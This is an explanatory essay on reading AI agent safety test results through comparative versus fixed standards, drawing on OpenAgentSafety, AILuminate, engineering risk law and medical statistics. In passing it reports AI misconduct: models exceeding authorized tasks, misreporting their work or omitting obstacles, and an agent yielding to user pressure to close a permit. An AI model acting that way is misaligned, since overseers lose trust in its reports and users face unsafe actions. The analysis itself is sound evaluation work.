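# Relative and absolute safety metrics in comparisons of imperfect AI agents

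## What a safety score can be used to claim

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that uses tools over several steps to finish a task a person has given it. It may run code, edit files, send messages or browse the web. The announcement of *The Second Workshop on Agents in the Wild*, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, which uses a web browser to book a trip. An agent's mistakes can go beyond the bad text a chatbot might produce. It may, for example, delete a folder before anyone checks its work, and the announcement lists irreversible consequences among the risks that set agents apart from plain language models.

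Researchers test agents for safety mainly by giving several of them the same tasks and counting how often each does something unsafe. A relative reading of the counts compares the agents with each other, and an absolute reading compares each agent with a limit on unsafe behaviour. The choice between the readings hardly matters if the best agent also meets the limit, but it matters a great deal when every agent exceeds the limit and one acts unsafely less often than the rest.

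### How an agent safety test works

Each task in such a test gives the agent a chance to do harm. In one, a user asks the agent to run a script that adds an event to a calendar, but the script also contains a command that deletes files. A careful agent reads the script first and refuses to run it. The agent's tools work, but they run inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where a mistake does no real damage.

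When the agent stops, a judge decides whether it took an action the test counts as unsafe. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model. The violation rate is the share of tasks with an unsafe action. A results table has one row for each agent and at least one column of rates.

### A test in which every agent did badly

In *OpenAgentSafety* (2025), published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues ran a test of this kind on seven models. They wrote 80 tasks by hand, used GPT-4o to produce variants with different people and settings, and checked all 356 resulting tasks themselves. The agents had a command line, a file system, a Python interpreter and a browser that opened local copies of real web applications, such as the code-hosting site GitLab. In many tasks, they could also exchange messages with simulated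 colleagues or customers played by a language model.

The tasks cover eight kinds of risk, including data loss, privacy breaches, financial loss and legal violations. In some, the user is malicious. In others, the user means well but a third party does not. For example, a recently fired employee asks the agent to loosen the access rules on a company's code so that he can keep working on it. Other tasks involve no ill will, but the quick way to finish is unsafe, such as writing a secret access key straight into a program.

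Vijayvargiya and colleagues assessed the agent's safety in two ways. After the agent had finished, a script written for each task checked the files, databases and websites for damage. The model GPT-4.1 also read the record of the agent's reasoning and actions and chose one of four labels: the agent never reached the point of risk, behaved safely, attempted something unsafe without completing it, or completed the unsafe act. The model can detect an attempt that left no trace, and the script can detect damage that the model missed, most often in cases involving passwords and other credentials.

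| Model | Unsafe by model judge, all tasks | Unsafe by script, all tasks | Never reached the point of risk | Unsafe by model judge, tasks that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 39.7% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 30.6% | 19.6% | 40.3% | 51.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.1% | 16.8% | 48.9% | 62.8% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 33.5% | 17.4% | 46.3% | 62.2% |
| GPT-5 | 34.3% | 34.0% | 34.8% | 52.6% |
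| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 17.9% | 45.0% | 65.8% |
| o3-mini | 41.3% | 18.3% | 43.3% | 72.7% |

The paper's headline range, 49% to 73%, comes from the last column. That column excludes tasks in which the agent never reached the point of risk, typically because it could not log in or navigate a website. Over all tasks, which is how the violation rate is defined here, the model judge's range is 30% to 41%. The choice of denominator also changes how the agents rank. DeepSeek-R1 has a lower rate than GPT-5 over all tasks but a clearly higher one over tasks in which the agent reached the point of risk, because DeepSeek-R1 got stuck early in nearly half of all tasks.

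These rates are probably too low. Two human experts reviewed 100 of GPT-4o's runs and found unsafe behaviour in about 72%, while the model judge, GPT-4.1, had found it in about 36%. Much of the gap arose because the judge treated error messages as evidence that the agent had made no progress. But every task was designed to contain a danger, and most ordinary work contains none, so 30% is not an estimate of the share of real jobs that would go wrong.

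GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 had already succeeded GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 when the test ran. All three developers have released newer models since, so the table is weak evidence about current systems.

### Agents A and B

An invented example avoids these complications of real results. Agents A and B attempt the same 200 tasks. A breaks a safety rule in 80 of them and B in 68, so their violation rates are 40% and 34%. The organisation that wants to use one of them decided beforehand to accept a rate of at most 1%, which allows two violations in 200 tasks. This limit is a fixed standard because it does not depend on how other agents perform.

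### Three claims from one table

Someone may use these numbers to claim that B is safer than A (a comparative claim), that B is safe enough to use (a threshold claim), or that agents are getting safer (a progress claim). These claims need different evidence.

The claim "B is safer than A" requires that both agents faced the same tasks, tools and judge, and that the difference between them is too large to put down to chance. It also assumes that B's violations are not much worse than A's, since a violation rate gives equal weight to a leaked salary list and a wiped server. It does not require a standard for acceptable safety. In the OpenAgentSafety results, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5 had significantly lower unsafe behaviour rates than the other four models, with no reliable differences within either group. The data therefore support "Sonnet 4 is safer than o3-mini" but not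 "Sonnet 4 is safer than GPT-5". Even the supported claim depends on using the model judge, since by the script's count o3-mini did damage in fewer tasks than Sonnet 4 (18% against 30%).

The claim "B is safe enough" does not depend on agent A. It is true if B's violation rate in a particular use is at or below the standard set for that use. The test result is evidence for the claim only to the extent that the test tasks resemble that use. B had 68 violations where the standard allows two, so it could be safe enough only if the test were very unrepresentative.

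The progress claim is about a population of agents over time. It needs results from at least two dates, using the same test and judge each time. It also needs a rule for which agents count at each date, which could be the best one, the average new release, or the one most people use. The single test of A and B provides none of this and doesn't even record which agent is older.

OpenAgentSafety includes two pairs of older and newer models, and its results show that a claim of progress can depend on how unsafe behavior is measured. The rate of unsafe behavior over all tasks, as counted by the model judge, fell slightly from GPT-4o to GPT-5 (36.2% to 34.3%) and from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4 (30.6% to 29.6%). The rate counted by the script rose in both pairs, from 17.9% to 34.0% and from 19.6% to 29.6%. This may be because more capable agents finish more of the unsafe acts they start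 and so leave more damage for a script to detect, but Vijayvargiya and colleagues did not test that explanation. The comparison also depends on the kind of task, as Sonnet 4 did much better than Sonnet 3.7 when the user meant well but worse when the user was malicious.

None of the three claims implies another. Three invented cases show this, since exactly one claim is true in each. The percentages are true violation rates, so they have no sampling error. Progress means that the average rate for this year's two agents is lower than last year's average.

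| Case | Last year's average | Agent A | Agent B | B safer than A? | B within 1%? | Progress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 34% | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.8% | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | 60% | 34% | 40% | No | No | Yes |

Case 1 uses the same rates as the running example and adds a previous year in which the field did better. B is safer than A, but it fails the standard, and the field has got worse. In case 2, the organisation could accept B under its own rule, even though B is less safe than A and the average has risen since last year. In case 3, the field improves greatly, from 60% to 37%, but B is still neither the safer agent nor an acceptable one.

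Even two true claims together do not necessarily imply the third. If last year's average in case 1 had been 60%, B would be safer than A and agents would have improved, but B would still be at 34%.

### Why "safer" does not imply "safe"

In English, it is easy to slip from the comparative claim to the threshold claim because "safer" contains "safe". Linguists call "safe" a gradable adjective because it describes a property that comes in degrees. For some gradable adjectives, the comparative form clearly doesn't imply the plain form, as when one rod is longer than another but both are short.

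*Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates* (Kennedy and McNally, 2005) explains this by the standard a thing must meet for the plain adjective to describe it. For "long", context sets the standard, roughly as a norm for things of that kind. Other adjectives, such as "dry", have a scale with an end, and that end normally serves as the standard. Strictly, a dry floor has no moisture on it. So if the floor is drier than the countertop, the countertop cannot be dry, while the floor may be dry or merely less wet.

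Kennedy and McNally also give "safe" a scale with a maximum, because a treatment can be "completely safe" while "completely dangerous" sounds odd. If "safe" therefore works like "dry", "B is safer than A" implies that A is not safe but leaves open whether B is.

That reading may be too strict. In *Total Adjectives vs. Partial Adjectives*, Rotstein and Winter discuss the pair "safe" and "dangerous". On their account, a thing is safe if it is no more dangerous than whatever counts as zero danger in the context. The standard for "clean" also depends on context: a cloth without visible spots is clean enough for a dress, but a bandage must be sterile. Two towels can both be clean with one cleaner than the other, and by the same reasoning two agents could both be safe with one safer. If so, calling one agent safer does not imply that the other is unsafe, contrary to the strict reading. It also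 does not imply that the safer agent is safe, since Rotstein and Winter expect people to be able to call one of two dirty dresses the cleaner.

A fixed standard states how much danger counts as none in a particular context. Once the organisation has set a limit of 1%, "safe enough" has a definite meaning for its purposes, and B does not qualify. Without a stated limit, readers of "B is safer" each apply their own.

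Failing the standard does not by itself make B dangerous. Rotstein and Winter allow for a middle ground between "safe" and "dangerous". Their example is a road so bumpy that it is certainly not safe, though a careful driver could cope with it. A violation rate can't show whether B is in this middle ground or is dangerous, because that depends on how much harm its violations do and how many tasks it will face.

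## Fixed standards and standards set by comparison

Agent B fails the organisation's fixed standard of 1%. If the organisation had asked only that B do better than A, B would pass with the same 68 violations. "Better than A" is a comparative standard, which is set by the performance of a reference, such as another model, an earlier version or a human who does the same job.

Fixed and comparative standards both need a numerical threshold. For a fixed standard, it can come from the amount of harm people are prepared to accept. For a comparative standard, it comes from measuring the reference and deciding how much better or worse than the reference a new system may be.

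### Deriving a permitted violation rate

To work out a limit, the organisation needs to know how much harm from the agent it will tolerate in a year, how many tasks could go wrong (the exposure) and how much harm an average violation does (the severity). The expected harm in a year is exposure × violation rate × severity. That stays within the tolerable amount as long as

violation rate ≤ tolerable harm ÷ (exposure × severity).

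Suppose the organisation gives its agent 50,000 tasks a year and estimates that one in 50, or 1,000, contains a danger like those in the test. The calculation uses only these 1,000 tasks because the test measures violations per dangerous task. If a violation costs $500 on average to put right and the organisation will tolerate losses of $5,000 a year, the permitted rate is 5,000 ÷ (1,000 × 500), or 1%. Over the same 1,000 tasks, agent B's violations would cost about $170,000 a year and agent A's about $200,000.

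The permitted rate depends on how much the organisation uses the agent and how severe the violations are. If the organisation doubles its use, the permitted rate falls to 0.5%. Severity can change the rate much more, because a few terrible violations can greatly raise the average cost. If one violation in 100 destroys a customer database at a cost of $1 million and the rest still cost $500, the average rises to $10,495 and the permitted rate falls below 0.05%. An organisation worried about destroyed databases would do better to set a separate limit for them than to count them in a single rate.

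The organisation decides how much harm to tolerate, but it has to estimate exposure and severity, and those estimates may be poor for a new kind of system. If it knows only that the average violation costs between $100 and $2,500, its limit could be anywhere from 5% down to 0.2%. B fails at either end of that range, so the organisation can reject B without a better estimate. An agent with a rate of 2% would pass at 5% and fail at 0.2%, so the organisation would need a better estimate to judge it. It would also need many more than 200 test tasks to show that an agent meets a limit near 0.2%.

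### Safety integrity levels and "reasonably practicable"

Engineers have long made calculations of this sort for equipment such as emergency shutdown valves. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts protective functions into four safety integrity levels according to how rarely they must fail. These are the bands for a function that has to act no more than about once a year:

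| Safety integrity level | Probability of failing when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The level depends on how much the function must reduce the risk. Suppose pressure in a tank would become dangerous once every ten years, and the operator will tolerate an explosion once in 20,000 years. The shutdown valve may then fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed, or 0.05%, which puts it in level 3. For functions that work continuously, the standard limits failures per hour instead.

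If each dangerous task counts as an occasion when the agent's caution must work, the organisation's 1% limit is the boundary between levels 1 and 2. B fails on 34% of these occasions, so it would not reach level 1.

The analogy is imperfect because an agent's violations are more like software faults than like a worn valve. Failure probabilities suit parts that wear out at random, but a software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the wrong input arrives. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on development and checking methods that get stricter with each level, rather than on a predicted failure rate. Engineers have no agreed methods for building a language model that reliably reaches a given level.

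A fixed limit also gives nobody a reason to improve a system that already meets it. British safety law deals with this by requiring employers to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, an employer may leave out a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety Executive, the British regulator, set rough limits for this duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below 1 in a million, it usually asks for no further action. Between those limits, the employer must keep reducing the risk until the cost of any further measure would be grossly disproportionate.

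For an agent, this principle would apply in addition to the 1% limit. Suppose a later agent, C, has a violation rate of 0.8%, which costs the organisation $4,000 a year. If a confirmation step before every deletion would halve that rate for $500 a year, the organisation should add it, even though C already meets the limit. If the step would cost $200,000 a year, the organisation could leave it out. A developer could weigh the overhead of real safeguards in the same way. For example, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. The principle would not make B acceptable, because B is far above the limit and the organisation would have to reduce its rate or do without it.

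### GPT-6.1 Astra and its developer's standard

OpenAI applied its own standard in September 2026 when it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to launch the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, where it would handle complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to the user.

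Jain's explanation refers to a bar and doesn't mention competitors, which suggests a fixed standard. But Rai also reports, from the *Wall Street Journal*, that GPT-6.1 Astra showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. An outsider therefore can't tell whether the new model exceeded a set rate of unauthorised actions or was just worse than the old one.

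OpenAI's next release suggests that the company does not require a new model to be at least as good as the old one on every measure. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the system card, the safety document that accompanied the launch. The card reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. OpenAI may have a fixed bar that both models cleared, or it may compare them overall.

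OpenAI has published parts of its standard in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI updated it in October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully meet the update. The Model Spec therefore describes an aim, and a model can go on sale without meeting it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It forbids releasing a model with certain dangerous capabilities until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. The framework specifies a severity but no tolerable probability, so nobody outside the company can do the division in the formula above. An internal advisory group assesses the remaining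 risk and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether the model is safe enough to deploy.

The figures OpenAI publishes are often comparative. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model had produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal test of computer use. Elsewhere, OpenAI refers to a "very high standard for alignment" for models with advanced cyber capabilities, but it does not appear to have published the rate of unauthorised actions at which a model would fail. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that it has a standard and will give up a planned release to keep to it, but outsiders cannot apply that standard or check whether it changes.

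### "At least as good" on rails and roads

Comparative standards also have a history in engineering. The French railway rule *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good", requires a new train, metro or tram system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing system. The word "overall" allows trade-offs, so a driverless metro could have slightly more accidents at its doors than the line it replaces if it prevents enough collisions to make up for them. Engineers use the existing line's level of safety as the minimum, so they do not have to decide how many deaths are tolerable.

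Automated cars are usually judged against human driving. In 2017, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry argued that authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human drivers, "in other words a positive balance of risks". Engineers have since adopted the phrase "positive risk balance". The requirement applies to total harm, so a car could meet it while causing some crashes that a human driver would have avoided.

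How strict a comparative standard is depends on the reference chosen. The average for human drivers includes those who are drunk or exhausted. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a higher reference, "careful and competent human drivers", so a car could be safer than the average driver and still fail the British test.

A comparison can also produce a fixed standard. The European Union's 2022 rules for automated driving systems give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation, based on data on existing road accidents. The limit comes from human driving, but it does not change each time human driving gets better or worse.

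### AILuminate's grades

MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes benchmarks, combines both kinds of standard in AILuminate, a safety test for chat systems. The test sends a system single prompts on 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy, and specialised models judge which responses violate the rules. *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* defines the reference for comparison as a composite of the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning models with downloadable weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters.

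Four of the five grades depend on that reference. The table applies the rules to two invented references, with violations in 8% and 2% of responses.

| Grade | Rule | Reference at 8% | Reference at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 24% | Above 6% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | Above 12%, up to 24% | Above 3%, up to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 4% to 12% | 1% to 3% |
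| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | Below 4% | Below 1% |
| Excellent | Fixed limit | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

With the reference's violation rate at 8%, a system at 12% still gets Good, although it produces 50% more violations than the reference. The official test has 12,000 prompts in each language, so this system would have given 1,440 violating responses in that language, compared with fewer than 12 for an Excellent system.

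A system with a 4% violation rate also gets Good when the reference is at 8%. If the reference then improves to 2%, the same system has twice as many violations as the reference and drops to Fair, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Conversely, if the reference worsened from 8% to 12%, a system at 18% would rise from Fair to Good. MLCommons ties each official score to a specific release of the benchmark, so a change of reference does not alter earlier grades. A reader who compares grades from different releases still needs to know the reference's score in each.

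Readers can mistake the grade "Good" for a claim that a system meets a fixed standard, when the grade is a comparison with other systems. In its FAQ, MLCommons describes the grade as a "competitive" level of safety given the state of the art in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in another. A system can be competitive with poor rivals without being acceptable for any particular use. If A were the reference for the agent test, B would have 0.85 times as many violations as A and would be graded Good with a violation rate of 34%. MLCommons does warn that good grades do not mean a system is free of risk, and AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) reported the warning given at the launch that the grading is relative.

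The Excellent grade avoids this problem because its limit stays at 0.1% regardless of the reference's rate. But MLCommons presents that figure as its "current ideal goal", and it could not derive a single limit from tolerable harm for a general chat system, because exposure and severity vary between uses. The fixed limit could also make the Very Good grade impossible to get if the reference became very safe. If the reference's rate fell to 0.2%, a system would have to score below 0.1% to beat half that rate, and any system that did so would get Excellent instead.

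Version 1.1 added French but kept the scale's multiples, which MLCommons still showed in June 2026. For agents, MLCommons (2026) has published a draft that instead uses ascending maturity levels, with new principles at each one. The lowest level, "research grade", leaves room for scientific inquiry and the development of capabilities.

### A "low-risk" group below 40%

A label can also look like a fixed standard when its number comes from the results themselves. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 1,072 scenarios in which a simulated user pressures the agent over several turns. In one scenario about building permits, a summary states that a building has passed every inspection, but the records show that it still needs a fire-safety reinspection. The user keeps asking the agent to use the summary and close the permit. One agent looked up the records,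 reported finding no problem and closed the permit.

The attack success rate in this test is the share of runs that a judge model labels unsafe, and it averaged 47.1%. Jia and colleagues sort the agents into groups, with three above 70%, five around 50%, and a "low-risk group" below 40%. Two Claude models were below 10%.

They present the groups as layers in the results and do not derive the 40% line from an estimate of harm. "Low risk" therefore means low compared with the other agents in this set. The label applies equally to a model with a 9% rate and one with B's rate of 34%, which would behave unsafely in about one scenario in three. Ordinary use would probably produce lower rates, because the simulated users push hard for the unsafe action, but that is a reason to estimate exposure before calling any of these rates low.

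### Rivals as the reference

Some developers' safety frameworks allow the strictness of their rules to depend partly on a comparison with competitors. The argument for this is based on marginal risk, the risk a new model adds to what already exists. If a criminal can already get dangerous help from another company's model, the argument goes, a similar model with similar safeguards adds little risk.

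OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (AiNews, *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. To adjust its requirements, OpenAI must confirm that the rival has created the risk, publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

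This is the April 2025 version of the framework. Constantin reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it, and the company does not appear to have published a replacement, so the clause may change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision in its October 2024 version, which Anthropic has since rewritten.

The framework also contains comparisons that avoid this problem because their baselines are fixed. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. A threshold for AI research compares a model's effect with how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024. If these baselines moved forward each year, each new model might add only a little to the last one, and a long series of small additions could bring the company to a dangerous capability without any model crossing a threshold.

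The argument from marginal risk is much stronger for misuse than for an agent's own mistakes. A criminal who cannot get help from one model can turn to another, so withholding the first may prevent little harm. But if B deletes a company's files, the deletion is just as harmful even if another agent is equally careless. The comparison matters only if the company would otherwise have used that other agent.

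### How comparative standards can drift

A standard that allows each new system to be slightly worse than the last can permit a large decline over time. Medical researchers have studied this problem in non-inferiority trials, which test whether any loss of effectiveness from a new treatment, compared with the current one, stays within a limit chosen in advance. They run these trials when the new treatment has another advantage, such as fewer side effects.

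Suppose the current drug cures 90% of patients and researchers will accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points. A new drug that cures 87% can pass and become the current drug, and the next can then pass at 84%. After five such steps the cure rate has fallen to 75%, a decline statisticians call "biocreep". If 75% of patients would have recovered without treatment, the latest drug does nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to agents. If a developer allows each release up to 1.5 times the violation rate of the one before, a rate of 2% can rise to 3%, then 4.5%, and reach about 15% after five releases, even though every release meets the standard.

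Biocreep seems to be less common in practice than the arithmetic might suggest. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials*, simulated series of trials and found that biocreep was rare unless the effect of the current treatment changed from one trial to the next, as can happen when bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic. Soonawala and colleagues (2010) pooled 170 published non-inferiority trials and found that, on average, the new treatments did about as well as the standard ones. This is reassuring about single steps, but failed trials may have gone unpublished, and an average across many diseases could hide small losses in a particular chain of treatments.

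The exception in the simulations is worrying for AI agents because a reference agent's performance can change even if the agent itself does not. An agent that broke the rules in 2% of last year's tasks may do so far more often once attackers have found its weaknesses or users have given it access to more tools. A new agent that matches it today would then be breaking the rules in more than 2% of tasks. The blogger thezvi makes a related argument about GPT-6.2 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow as models advance, so he takes scores similar to the previous model's as a sign that safety is not keeping up.

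How far a standard can drift depends on its reference. AILuminate uses the best two small open models, so its reference should get worse only if the tests become harder or better models leave the pool. OpenAI's clause has a different weakness, which is that a developer that hasn't promised to stay more protective than the others can lower the level that developers who have promised must beat. Two developers who both make this promise can't lower each other's level, because only one of them can be the more protective. A developer can prevent most drift between its own releases by continuing to test new systems against the original reference on the same tasks, as well as against the latest reference.

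### The defence of comparative standards

Supporters of comparative standards can reply that a fixed limit is often more arbitrary than it looks. The organisation based its 1% on a tolerable loss of $5,000, when it could have justified $3,000 or $20,000 equally well, and on an estimate of severity that might be wrong by a factor of five. Human drivers and existing railways have long accident records, and people already live with the risks they create. A regulator who asks a new system to do at least as well does not have to justify a tolerable number of deaths.

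That advantage depends on having a reference whose risk people accept. A railway has one, but A is not a suitable reference for B, because A breaks the rules in 40% of the test tasks and the organisation would not accept it either. A human employee who does the same work would be a better reference, provided someone measures the employee on the same tasks.

A fixed limit may also be unattainable for now. If every agent fails a 1% limit, the result does not help a buyer choose between an agent at 2% and one at 40%. Developers may also focus less on a target that nobody can reach than on a rival they can beat. These are good reasons to publish comparisons alongside the limit, but they do not justify raising it, because the harm an organisation can tolerate does not increase when agents are bad.

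The most practical argument for a standard set by comparison is that refusing a better system can keep a worse one in use. If the organisation already relies on A for its 1,000 dangerous tasks a year, it can expect about 400 violations, compared with about 340 if it switched to B. Rejecting B because it misses the 1% limit would mean about 60 more violations a year for as long as A stays in place. But if the organisation would otherwise give those tasks to careful employees, or not do them at all, rejecting B could prevent most of the 340 violations.

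An organisation can use each kind of standard for a different decision. It might replace A with B at once because B does less harm, but give neither agent new kinds of work until its rate is at most 1%. If it uses only the comparison, B becomes the new reference, and the next agent needs a rate below 34%.

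## Ratios, differences and risk that accumulates with use

Switching from A to B would spare the organisation about 60 violations a year. B's developer could describe the same improvement as 15% fewer violations or a 10% higher safety score. A critic could point out that B still breaks the rules 34 times as often as the limit allows. All four statements are correct, but they suit different decisions.

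### Four measures for A and B

In the formulas below, pA and pB are the two violation rates.

| Measure | Formula | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction | pA − pB | 40% − 34% = 6 percentage points |
| Relative risk reduction | (pA − pB) ÷ pA | 6 ÷ 40 = 15% |
| Odds ratio | [pB ÷ (1 − pB)] ÷ [pA ÷ (1 − pA)] | (34 ÷ 66) ÷ (40 ÷ 60) ≈ 0.77 |
| Gap to the standard | violation rate − limit | 39 points for A, 33 points for B |

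The organisation needs the absolute risk reduction to work out what switching would achieve. Multiplying 6 percentage points by its 1,000 dangerous tasks a year gives the 60 violations. The inverse, 1 ÷ 0.06, is about 17, so B prevents one violation for every 17 dangerous tasks it does in A's place. Doctors calculate the same figure for drugs and call it the number needed to treat.

The relative risk reduction is more useful when real work is less dangerous than the test. Only one in 50 of the organisation's tasks contains a danger. If neither agent breaks a rule in the harmless tasks, A's violation rate over all 50,000 tasks is 0.8% and B's is 0.68%. The absolute reduction is 0.12 percentage points, down from 6 in the test, but the relative reduction is still 15%. Similarly, a drug's relative effect is often about the same for patients at high and low risk, so a doctor can multiply it by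 a patient's own risk to estimate the absolute benefit. The relative effect of changing agents may be less consistent. In the OpenAgentSafety results, the change from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 depended on the user's intentions, so no single percentage describes it.

The odds of a violation are the number of violations divided by the number of safe tasks, which is 80 to 120 for A and 68 to 132 for B. Dividing B's odds by A's gives an odds ratio of 0.77. Counting safe tasks instead of violations only inverts this ratio, to 1.29, so the comparison doesn't depend on which outcome the tester counts. Logistic regression, a standard method for analysing yes-or-no results, also produces odds ratios directly. However, a reader may take 0.77 to mean 23% fewer violations, when the true reduction is 15%. This mistake matters less at low rates, because the odds and the rate are then almost equal.

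Percentage changes in a "safety score", the share of tasks without a violation, are harder to interpret. B's score of 66 is 10% higher than A's score of 60. But reducing an agent's violation rate from 98% to 97% would raise its score by 50%, from 2 to 3, while halving the rate from 2% to 1% would raise it by only about 1%, from 98 to 99.

The gap to the standard is the right measure for the claim that B is safe enough, because it is the only measure that uses the limit. B closes 6 of the 39 points between A and the limit, or about 15%. That share is close to the relative risk reduction only because the limit is close to zero. If the limit were 20%, B would close 30% of the gap.

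The number of further improvements needed to bring an agent within the limit depends on whether they repeat the difference or the ratio. If each successor to B takes off another 6 points, the sixth will meet the limit, but if each cuts the previous rate by 15%, it will take 22 successors. A comparison of two agents provides no evidence about which pattern to expect.

### Why a ratio needs its baseline

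The same relative reduction can describe very different situations, as these three invented improvements show.

| Fall in violation rate | Relative reduction | Violations prevented in 1,000 dangerous tasks | New rate compared with the 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 34% | 15% | 60 | 34 times the limit |
| 4% to 3.4% | 15% | 6 | 3.4 times the limit |
| 0.4% to 0.34% | 15% | 0.6 | About a third of the limit |

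The first improvement prevents 100 times as many violations as the last, but only the last agent meets the standard. Someone told only that an agent commits "15% fewer violations" can't tell which of these agents is meant. The 89% fall in unintended outcomes that OpenAI announced for GPT-6 Astra is just as ambiguous when quoted alone, because it could be a fall from 50% to 5.5% or from 0.5% to 0.055%.

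A difference can also mislead without its baseline. A reduction of one percentage point is small for A, but it would halve the violation rate of an agent at 2% and bring that agent within the limit. Giving both rates avoids this problem because readers can calculate all the other figures from them.

Experiments in medicine suggest that relative figures also make a benefit look larger. In *The Framing Effect of Relative and Absolute Risk*, Malenka and colleagues (1993) described two equally effective drugs to outpatients, stating one drug's benefit in relative terms and the other's in absolute terms. About 57% chose the drug with the relative figure, and about 15% chose the other.

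*Using Alternative Statistical Formats for Presenting Risks and Risk Reductions* (Akl et al., 2011), a Cochrane review, covers 35 studies of how people respond to these formats. On average, people judged a benefit to be 0.41 standard deviations larger when they saw the relative reduction instead of the absolute one, and they found the relative figure 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive. They did not understand it any better. Health professionals reacted much like the public. The review rates the evidence as moderate in quality, partly because the studies used substitutes for real decisions, such as hypothetical choices.

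Buyers of AI agents may react in the same way, although these experiments were about treatments. The effect could be weaker for A and B than for many drugs, because their relative difference (15%) and absolute difference (6 points) are fairly close. A drug that halves a 2% risk reduces it by 50% in relative terms but by only one point in absolute terms, so the choice of figure can do much more to make the drug look effective.

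### The chance of at least one violation

A violation rate applies to one task, but the organisation will use its agent thousands of times. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in a dangerous task with probability p. It then completes the task without a violation with probability 1 − p. If the tasks are independent, meaning that what happens in one does not change the chances in the next, the probability of two tasks without a violation is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For k tasks it is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one violation is

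1 − (1 − p)^k.

The expected number of violations is k × p. The table compares an agent at 2% with one at 1%.

| Dangerous tasks | Chance of at least one violation at 2% | Chance of at least one violation at 1% | Expected violations at 2% and 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 10% | 0.2 and 0.1 |
| 100 | 87% | 63% | 2 and 1 |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 99.3% | 10 and 5 |

Halving the violation rate halves the expected number of violations for any number of tasks. If the rate falls from 2% to 1%, the chance of at least one violation nearly halves over ten tasks but barely changes over 500, even though the expected number of violations over 500 tasks falls from ten to five.

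The right measure depends on the harm. If each violation costs $500 to fix, the expected number of violations matters, and halving the violation rate halves the expected cost however often the agent works. If a single violation could destroy the company, the chance of at least one matters. Over 500 tasks, an agent with a 1% violation rate is then hardly better than one at 2%, because both are almost certain to commit at least one violation.

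The organisation's 1% limit permits about ten violations in 1,000 dangerous tasks. At that rate, a year without a violation is very unlikely. For a 95% chance of such a year, the organisation would need an agent with a violation rate of about 0.005%, nearly 200 times lower than its limit. A and B have much higher violation rates. Over just ten dangerous tasks, the chance of at least one violation is 99.4% for A and 98.4% for B.

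### When attempts are not independent

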